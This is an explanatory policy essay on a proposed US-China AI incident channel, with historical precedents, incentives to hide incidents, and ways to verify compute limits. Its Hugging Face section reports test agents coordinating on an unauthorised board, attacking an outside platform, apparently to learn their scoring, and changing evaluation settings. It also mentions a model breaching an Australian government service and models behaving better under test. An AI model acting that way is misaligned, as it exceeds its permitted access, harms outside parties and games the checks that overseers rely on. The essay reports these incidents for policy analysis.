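On September 20, 2026, in New York, American officials first proposed to China that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent suggested each side tell the other of incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described a means of communication rather than a treaty, and the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. Six days later, both governments announced that they had agreed to establish a channel.

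The channel still seemed to be a plan some weeks later. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on October 3 that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and that he thought Beijing would accept it. In a November 10 speech, summarised in *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026), Bessent said the two sides expected to establish a direct channel.

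| Public | Not public |
|---|---|
| The channel is between the two governments and works in both directions | Which incidents are serious enough to report |
| It is for AI incidents, which Washington calls "SI" incidents | Who staffs it on either side |
| Bessent expects each side to give prompt warning of serious incidents involving its own models | How soon a warning must come, and what either side must do after one |

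The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The talks in New York give some idea of what the Americans had in mind. According to Brown, Bessent told *The Axios Show* that the talks covered AI agents that nobody controls, and terrorists or criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Bessent's wording may be too narrow. In the same interview, he said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company, and that the incident had helped persuade Beijing that the technology was powerful. If each government had to report only on its own country's models, Washington would have no duty to tell Beijing about such a leak.

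A failure of a military system might have to be reported on a different line. At the September summit the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that a military working group on the subject met in Washington on November 2 and 3. If an American drone running on a commercial AI model strays toward a Chinese ship, officials will need to already know which line to use.

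### What the proposals would cover

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body whose members would agree on definitions, share routine information, set up a notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. Their proposal and Karson and Koh's recommendations both come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The table compares them with the policy memo and with the opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished.

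| Proposal | Who warns whom | What counts | Deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren | Each government warns the other | The two sides would define it | The two sides would set it | Joint consultation and review |
| Karson and Koh | Each government warns the other, voluntarily | Urgent danger to life or property that needs a large-scale response | None fixed, but faster than diplomatic cables | Exchange of technical facts, without blame |
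| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Each government warns the other, voluntarily | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or critical infrastructure disrupted for over an hour | 48 hours | Review by developers from both countries |
| GCSP | Companies warn the authorities | A list that includes stolen models, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and significant loss of control | About 72 hours | The company investigates and repairs |

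The proposals are mostly compatible because they deal with different steps. Under GCSP's proposal, companies would report an incident within 72 hours. Karson and Koh's channel would then relay the report to other countries. Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would be used to settle definitions before an incident and to study the incident afterwards.

Their thresholds differ widely, however. A crash between two self-driving cars, or one successful fraud with a cloned voice, could meet the memo's threshold. Officials who received dozens of such notices a week would soon stop reading them. Karson and Koh's threshold avoids this, but it excludes near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test and does no harm, and those may be the most useful warnings. The two governments could reserve urgent alerts for the most serious events and discuss near misses at regular meetings. Karson and Koh already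 want routine exchanges, so that the line works when a crisis comes.

A 72-hour window would match practice in public health, where World Health Organization rules give a government 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and another 24 to report it if it could be an international emergency. GCSP's article says the window would also match practice in aviation and nuclear power, but American airlines must report an accident immediately, and nuclear plants must report an emergency within an hour.

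The governments have also staffed the channel differently from what the proposals recommend. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side, with expertise from the government's AI testers, and that China's foreign ministry work with its internet regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first. The US Treasury has led for the Americans instead, which keeps the channel under civilian control but ties it to the trade talks.

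### Hotlines that worked, and calls that nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow diplomatic communication was. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph messenger, who the ambassador worried would stop on the way to chat with a girl. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev.

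The new line was a teleprinter rather than a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully, and operators tested the line every hour. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off toward it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. The Soviets could see the planes but not their purpose, and an AI incident channel is meant for very similar situations.

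In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They already had a hotline, and the agreement required them to use it in particular cases. The US-China announcement of September 2026 so far provides a means of talking but no duty to use it.

China and the United States opened a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a defence line in 2008. According to Karson and Koh, China did not answer American calls after NATO aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence line went unused when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the balloon incident of 2023. Calls on it require 48 hours' notice, which makes it useless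 in an emergency.

Hotlines have had some apparent success. According to Ruhl, American officials learned in 2020 that China's army feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the defence hotline to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Ruhl cautions that most hotline messages are secret, so nobody can say how often they prevent a crisis.

Beijing may have had several reasons for not picking up. A Chinese official may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has decided on a position. Silence is also a way to show anger. And China has long suspected that crisis lines mainly make it safer for American forces to patrol near its coast. It could be just as suspicious of an AI channel if it came to believe that the channel made it safer for American laboratories to be reckless.

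The military maritime talks have done better than the hotlines, despite long interruptions. Under a 1998 agreement, naval and air officers from both countries meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. The talks did not prevent the Hainan collision, and China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in 2024. The latest round was in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the officers reviewed how the two sides had kept to their rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027. Godek and Elmgren take these talks as their model, and think such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

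### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor number four at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. The outside world found out on the morning of April 28, when radiation set off an alarm at a nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. The Soviet government announced the accident in a few sentences on the television news at about 9 p.m. that day, some 68 hours after the explosion. That announcement would have met a 72-hour reporting deadline, although the radioactive cloud had already reached Scandinavia.

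Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it came into force that October. A state that has an accident must notify "forthwith" any country the radiation may affect, either directly or through the UN's nuclear agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then details such as the likely cause and the weather. Each member names a contact point that is available at all hours. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but states may report them voluntarily. That exception made the convention much easier for the nuclear powers to accept, and an AI agreement might need a similar one for military systems.

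The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air, and no government reported an accident. In 2019, Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source.

Two features of the convention would be hard to reproduce for AI. Radiation crosses borders and instruments can detect it, so a government that hides a large accident can expect others to notice, as the Soviet Union discovered. An AI system that escapes its makers' control inside a company's data centre may leave no trace outside. A nuclear plant's neighbours are also easy to identify, whereas an AI agent can enter computer systems in any country. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public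 parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, EconoTimes reports. A warning channel between the United States and China would not have alerted Australia.

### Why governments hide bad news

A government that reports an AI incident is harmed at once, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that admitting an incident does the government 10 units of harm, through lost trade and embarrassment. Hiding it does no harm if nobody finds out, and 15 units if somebody does. Reporting then does less harm on average only if the chance of discovery is above two thirds. That threshold falls to one third if other countries either halve the harm from admitting the incident or double the harm from being caught.

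Countries can suffer badly for reporting disease outbreaks honestly. Peru reported a cholera epidemic in 1991 and lost an estimated $770 million as other countries refused its seafood and tourists stayed away. South Africa reported the omicron variant on November 24, 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories later found omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's report, so the bans had targeted the country that searched hardest for the virus even though it was already present elsewhere.

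Concealment can be far more harmful to everyone else. The first known cases of SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but Beijing did not tell the World Health Organization about the outbreak until February 11, 2003. The disease went on to reach more than two dozen countries.

Emily Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, analysed outbreaks that the World Health Organization had publicised from 1996 to 2009. The rate at which somebody discovered an outbreak, once it had begun, rose by 7.3% a year, or about 2.5-fold over the 13 years. The rate at which the public heard about it rose by 6.2% a year, or about 2.2-fold. The study measured when news came out, regardless of who released it, so some of the improvement may be due to journalists and the internet rather than to franker governments.

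In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Catherine Worsnop found, using data on outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, that a country's ability to detect disease did not fully explain how promptly it reported them, and that fear of trade and travel barriers also caused delay. Better monitoring of AI inside companies would therefore not be enough to ensure prompt warnings. A government would still hesitate to send one if it expected new chip controls or a ban on its models in response.

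### Confidential reports and the problem of negligence

Several of the proposals try to make it easier for states to admit incidents. The policy memo calls for reporting that is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, because the two governments distrust each other. Karson and Koh would not use the channel to assign blame at all, and would have deliberate attacks by states handled elsewhere. Ding's model of warnings also favours confidentiality, but its reports go to defenders rather than to the rival.

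Aviation offers the best-known precedent. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach, but that airline had told only its own pilots. American regulators then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension. NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will use such a system, though we can't tell from that total how many crashes it has prevented.

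Critics object that confidentiality protects careless companies. A company that expects an incident to cost it less will spend less on preventing one, and if it can report the incident privately, customers and voters may never learn that it skipped a test. Aviation's reporting system limits this problem by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations from its protections, and regulators can still punish a pilot if they learn of a violation from another source.

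For AI, it helps to separate punishment abroad from punishment at home. China can promise not to impose sanctions on the United States for an incident that Washington reports, while American courts can still penalise the company. Bessent seems to favour holding developers responsible at home, since Brown quotes him as saying that the people at the laboratories must accept responsibility. But strict punishment at home discourages developers from reporting incidents, and without their reports Washington has nothing to pass on. A reasonable compromise would prevent a prompt report from being used in court, let investigators establish the facts by other means, and punish concealment more heavily than the original mistake.

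### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19 and changed evaluation settings.

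Hugging Face could see an intrusion on its own systems but not what the intruders were trying to achieve. OpenAI had the agents' records and was best placed to work that out. A foreign government that relied on public sources had to wait until August for METR's independent explanation. The US and China had no channel for AI incidents in July, so even if Washington had understood the event by then, it would have had no agreed way to explain it to Beijing.

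Would the break-in have met the proposed thresholds?

| Threshold | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| National security event, as Bessent proposed | Unclear | Washington would decide, and no definition is public |
| Karson and Koh | Doubtful | The behaviour was unexpected, but it is hard to say that it endangered life or property enough to need a large-scale response |
| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Possibly | Losses may have passed $200,000 once investigation and repairs are included |
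| GCSP | Yes, for a report by the company | The agents went outside their intended limits |

Godek and Elmgren set no threshold, but the break-in would suit the joint reviews they propose. A weakness of the stricter definitions is that they might exclude it, even though it was one of the year's most alarming AI incidents. Hundreds of agents worked together against an outside company without their developer's permission, and the next group might target a power grid. A threshold based only on damage would miss such warnings, so governments should probably add loss of control as a separate trigger.

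Beijing had good reason to care, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face. A Chinese analyst who saw only the intrusion could have taken it for an American operation to tamper with those models, since hundreds of coordinated attackers look more like a state's work than a test that went wrong. Or the analyst might have believed it was an accident but concluded that American agents were more advanced than Beijing had thought, which would be a reason to speed up. Washington could make the same mistakes about a Chinese laboratory, especially since Bessent already says that attackers are using Chinese models.

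A useful first message would have been short. It could have told Beijing that agents from an American company's test had entered a platform that hosts Chinese models, whether the company had stopped the agents, that nobody was known to have ordered the attack, and when the next update would come. Chinese developers could then have checked their files, even though the message would not have named the model or explained how it got in. Beijing would have had most trouble believing that nobody had ordered the attack, because a government that had ordered it would say the same. METR's findings would have supported the claim much better, but waiting for them would have delayed the warning until it was too late for anyone to act on it.

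OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot". On November 16 California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the allegation is true, a rule that shielded OpenAI from all consequences in return for a report would have protected the negligence that critics worry about. But the lawsuit may also lead other developers' lawyers to advise them to write down as little as possible about the next incident.

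## Making shared information believable without giving away secrets

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, offers a general explanation of why Beijing has difficulty believing an American denial. War wastes lives and money, so two states should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. They often fail to find one because each knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and has an *incentive to misrepresent* them to get better terms.

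States could lie about their AI progress in either direction. A state that is behind may exaggerate its progress to win concessions, while one that is ahead may understate it so that its rival does not hurry. A state that is racing in secret will say it has stopped. China therefore can't correct for possible lies by discounting every American claim by the same amount.

Honest statements can also be wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If Washington had asked OpenAI during those days whether its agents were attacking anyone, the company might have sincerely said no, and Washington might have passed that answer on to Beijing.

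A state can make its claims more believable by doing something that a liar would not do, or by letting its rival check.

### Signals that an insincere state would not send

Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), studied *costly signals*, which are gestures that only a sincere state is willing to make. His main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the UN that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. This was a costly signal because a leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep the tanks.

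Making a sacrifice doesn't by itself prove that a state is sincere, as the payoffs in the two games at the start show. Suppose a gesture persuades the rival to hold back, and that without it both sides race. A sincere state, with the stag hunt payoffs, gains 2 from the gesture because it gets 3 instead of 1. An insincere state, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, also gains 2, because it gets 4 by racing alone instead of 2 when both race. If both kinds of state must sacrifice the same amount to make the gesture, either both will make it or neither will.

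To be believable, a gesture has to hurt an insincere state more than a sincere one. Suppose a government agrees to put a third of its country's AI chips under foreign supervision. It might lose 0.5 units of benefit if it meant to use those chips for hospitals and offices, and 2.5 if it needed them for a secret training run. If being believed is worth more than 0.5 units but less than 2.5, only the sincere government would agree.

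Few gestures on AI would be harder for an insincere government to make than for a sincere one. Either kind can give speeches and fund safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a more demanding gesture, that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. A pause would hurt an insincere government more than a sincere one, but only if it were real. Western governments could watch Gorbachev's tanks leave Eastern Europe, whereas a company can announce a pause and keep training inside its laboratory. Most gestures of this kind on AI would need some verification of their own before a rival believed them.

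### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an attacker

Verification can make promises believable, but it can also expose secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also show the rival where and how to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable and is still safe for the monitored state to allow.

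Some invented numbers illustrate the condition. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, undetected cheating is worth 4 and an open race is worth 2. If detection leads to an open race, cheating stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches 50%. Suppose inspections may also leak a secret, which would lower the inspected state's payoff by 4. The agreement is worth only 1 more to that state than a race, so it can accept at most a 25% chance of a leak. Inspections that leak as often as they detect cheating can never meet both limits, but inspections that leak a third as often can, as long as the chance of detection is between 50% and 75%. A better method therefore leaks less for the same chance of detection, and it may not be the method that gives inspectors the most access.

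Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the Cold War superpowers. By their estimate, these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq is the clearest case. In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Saddam later told an FBI interrogator that he had also feared showing Iran how weak he was. The theory probably doesn't explain every failure, because a government that expects to win a race, or simply dislikes an agreement, can use secrecy as an excuse.

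Sharing believable information about data centres without giving away secrets looks achievable. Inspectors who count chips also see the power lines and cooling plant, which would help a saboteur, but satellites already show where the large sites are. Military sites are harder. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in them, which would leave rivals unable to rule out a secret training run there.

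Any verification method that lets a rival handle model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fails to keep them secret. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the theft of a copy cannot be undone. Inspectors therefore have to establish facts about the weights without seeing them.

Research methods are the hardest thing to verify without giving away secrets, because an inspector who knows enough to recognise a forbidden breakthrough can also pass it to their own country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would still restrict some research, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They accept that their plan risks leaking sensitive information. A less intrusive check is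 to watch where researchers go. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to gather many of them in a secret programme without someone noticing their absence.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state is using large numbers of chips as it declared, and that it has no undeclared large-scale uses at either known or hidden data centres. The second task is necessary because even a perfect inspection of one site would not detect a forbidden training run at another.

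Four facts about AI matter most, and each needs different evidence.

*The amount of compute* depends on how many chips a state has and how long they run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because many small sites can share one training run. According to a United Nations (2025) brief, TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Factory monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate. Chips that left the factory years ago are harder to track than new ones.

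*The kind of workload* mainly means whether chips are training a new model or running a finished one (inference). Inspectors can sometimes tell from the wiring. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates as large as the model itself, around 200 gigabytes for one with 100 billion parameters, while a page of text sent to a user is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The groups could then answer users' questions but not train efficiently together, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

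A safety test is authentic only if it was run on the model the developer actually uses. Some AI chips have a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. An American company could put its model there, Chinese testers could add their questions, and only the score would come out. Both sides would approve the software beforehand, and a digital fingerprint would show whether the tested model was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state, and the sealed area would not stop a model from behaving better when it recognises a test.

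It is awkward for a state to prove to a rival that its model weights are secure, because the rival wants them kept from terrorists but might like to steal them itself. Inspectors could check the total capacity of the data lines out of a building instead of examining its defences. If that capacity is no more than 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about nine days to send out one terabyte over those lines.

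The table compares ways to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues' six "layers" are the chip features, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle do this alone, and the others would cover its weak points.

| Means | What it shows | What it may reveal by accident | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | What the state claims, so that inspectors have something to check | Sites and future plans | Ready, but worth little alone |
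| **Satellite and energy data** | Where large sites are and roughly how much power they use | Little, since the rival needs no permission | In use, as a supplement |
| **Inspectors and cameras** | How many chips there are and whether any leave | Layout, suppliers and guards | Could start at once if states gave access |
| **Security features in chips** | Which code ran, and perhaps where the chip is | Potentially everything, if someone breaks the chip's security | Basic versions common, none proven against states |
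| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The same data, if the tap leaks | Small pilot |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | How hard the chips are working | When a big project starts | Meters exist, reliable analysis does not |
| **Whistleblowers** | Hidden sites and false declarations | Secrets unrelated to any breach | Could start soon, effect uncertain |
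| **Interviews** | Contradictions between staff accounts | Research ideas | Could start soon, effect uncertain |
| **National intelligence** | Potentially anything | Sources, if a state shows its evidence | In use, but hard for others to trust |
| **Cryptographic proofs** | That one agreed statement is true | Almost nothing, if the design is sound | Far too slow for frontier training |

The methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, are the most ready to use but the hardest to assess. A whistleblower in a secret state project risks prison or worse, so silence from a country's engineers is weak evidence that they have nothing to report. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

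That work has begun on a small scale. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described "a small group of engineers" working on it in August. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, one of the firms involved, describes a pilot that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes some of their work. Amodo is describing its own product, and the pilot is far smaller than a frontier training run, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

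Cryptographic proofs come closest to avoiding Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and are trained over many steps.

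Nuclear inspectors had a cruder version of the same idea. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the UN's nuclear agency developed instruments that measured the plutonium in a sealed container and showed only a green or red light. Engineers built working prototypes, but the governments never put them into use.

### Proving that a data centre stayed below a limit

Suppose the two countries ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit Scher and colleagues propose. The operator of an American data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have to show, without revealing its models, that it had complied for the past 30 days.

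An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use half of that. A forbidden run would then take about 556,000 chip-hours. The data centre had 7.2 million chip-hours in the month, so the operator has to account for more than 92% of them. The check could go as follows:

1. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras, so that they know if any leave or arrive.
2. The operator divides the month into slots of one hour on 100 chips, which makes 72,000 slots. For each slot it stores the code, the data and the state of the model, and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but the operator can't swap the file later without the inspectors noticing.
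3. The inspectors, who now hold all the fingerprints, choose some slots at random.
4. A small set of computers that both sides have vetted, inside the building and cut off from the outside, reruns the chosen slots. It reports only whether the results match, whether the work was training, and how many operations it took.
5. The inspectors add up the operations in each training run. If one run starts from the same fingerprint at which another ended, the operator has split a large run into smaller ones.

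To hide a forbidden run, the operator would have to falsify about 7.7% of the slots. Sixty random checks would cover less than a thousandth of the month's work but would have less than a 1% chance of missing every falsified slot. If the operator used less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed, it would need to falsify only half as many slots, and the inspectors would need about 120 checks for the same confidence.

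Sampling the work is easier than checking it. The calculation assumes that the vetted computers recognise every false slot they see, and Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems because an operator could design code and data to fool a rerun. Chips also give slightly different results each time they do the same work, so the inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches without letting an operator use them to hide cheating. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order". The inspectors also learn nothing from these checks about data centres that nobody declared.

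The separated groups of 128 chips would avoid most of this, but how well they work depends on the limit on operations. One group working alone would need about 50 years to reach 10^26 operations, the figure in the South Korean and Chinese rules, and about six months to reach 10^24. If the limit were 10^24, inspectors would have to look inside the groups as well.

### Cheaper training weakens the checks

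A limit on compute restrains capability only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, as researchers find better methods. The table shows how this would affect a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

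| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the capability takes 10^24 operations | Years until 16 H100s could reach it in a year of training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.5 |

At the fast end, negotiators could take longer to agree on a limit than the limit would stay useful. Governments can lower it every year, but then it covers more harmless work. They can monitor smaller clusters, but that means inspecting thousands of ordinary companies and universities. Or they can restrict research into better methods. Barnett thinks this is necessary if restraint is to last more than a few months, but it is the hardest option to check without giving away secrets. Watching human researchers will not help much if AI systems do the research.

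Verification becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. A frontier model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few chips, so inspectors would have to watch the small clusters that run models as well as the large ones that train them. Barnett adds that a state that deleted every copy of such a model might be unable to prove it.

If nobody trusts the monitoring, rivals could still switch chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This is easy to check and reveals almost nothing about a country's AI, but it also stops everything the chips were doing, including work that nobody wanted to ban.

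### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, and later counts exceed 1,300. The letter asks for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Experts consulted by Fortune said that no single company could credibly slow down, and that the companies wanted government-backed checks that a slowdown was really happening.

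In September Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for concern, that AI is speeding up the development of its own successors and that agents like those in the Hugging Face break-in could soon do catastrophic damage. The proposal has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
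- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents them from coordinating.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Amodei calls using embedded evaluators the key step for verification, and he committed Anthropic to it at once. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported pacing too. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include both the evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

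Embedded evaluators would help the US government know what its own companies are doing, but they would do less to convince China. METR, the organisation Amodei suggests, is American. A Chinese evaluator with the same access would see the research methods that Anthropic most wants to protect, so Coe and Vaynman's condition would not be met. The arrangement could, however, produce records that foreign inspectors might later check with narrower tools.

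The critics disagree with one another as well as with Amodei. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank, but no similar penalties back up voluntary evaluators. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. In Kydd's terms, a delay would have been a more convincing signal than an essay. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers the point about penalties, if Congress acts on it.

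Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is sympathetic to pacing but complains that nobody knows what it means or how anyone would enforce it. That matters more for verification than for politics, because an inspector needs a quantity to measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. This describes the danger better than a compute limit, but capability is harder for an inspector to check from outside. Fudenberg and Koh mention other critics who think government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

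Lifland thinks Amodei asks for too little. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. Amodei replies in effect that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. A Chinese official could reasonably read it as a plan to slow China first and negotiate afterwards, because Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while holding firm on export controls. But the tools need not be one-sided, since a method for proving that no large training run took place works equally well in either country.

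### How much checking is enough

No method will catch every violation, and arms control has never required that. The American negotiator Paul Nitze argued in the 1980s that verification was adequate if the United States could detect a militarily significant breach early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. Verification that missed a few hundred hidden chips would fail a strict standard but might meet Nitze's, if the chips could not produce a decisive model before the other side found them. The time available to find them shrinks every year as training gets cheaper.

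Several mediocre checks can add up to a good one. If six independent methods each have a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is about 95%. But methods that share a weakness can fail together. If three of the six relied on chips that a state had compromised, the chance would fall to about 78%.

More checks also bring more false alarms. For example, chips that seem to be missing may just be broken. If each of the six checks wrongly reported a violation once in 20 years on average, the two governments would face a false accusation roughly every three or four years. They would need an agreed way to investigate an accusation before either side resumed racing.

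A state may also comply with a rule that does not make anyone safer. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking whether a state complies from checking whether the rule improves safety. Inspectors can show that training a model took fewer operations than the agreed limit, but somebody else has to show that models below that limit are safe.

Verification might not change any government's mind either. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the blogger nacicankaya wants much more work on the technology but does not expect its availability to be decisive while governments still see more reward than risk in racing. It would become valuable later, if leaders became frightened and had little time, because they could then use only the tools that engineers had already tested.

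### Sharing something before there is an agreement

States can start before the best tools are available. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual route that begins with domestic regulation. At first, companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, and later they would submit an assessment of its risks. They would then meet stricter security standards, and auditors would receive anonymous reports on how the largest data centres were being used. An auditor might send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is doing. Physical inspections and independent safety tests would follow, and an international agency would eventually check that countries applied their own rules.

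When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required companies to report large training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the access scheme of June 2026 is voluntary, so the United States would have to rebuild the first stage. Lifland and colleagues also favour starting with domestic rules. They argue that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from or steal.

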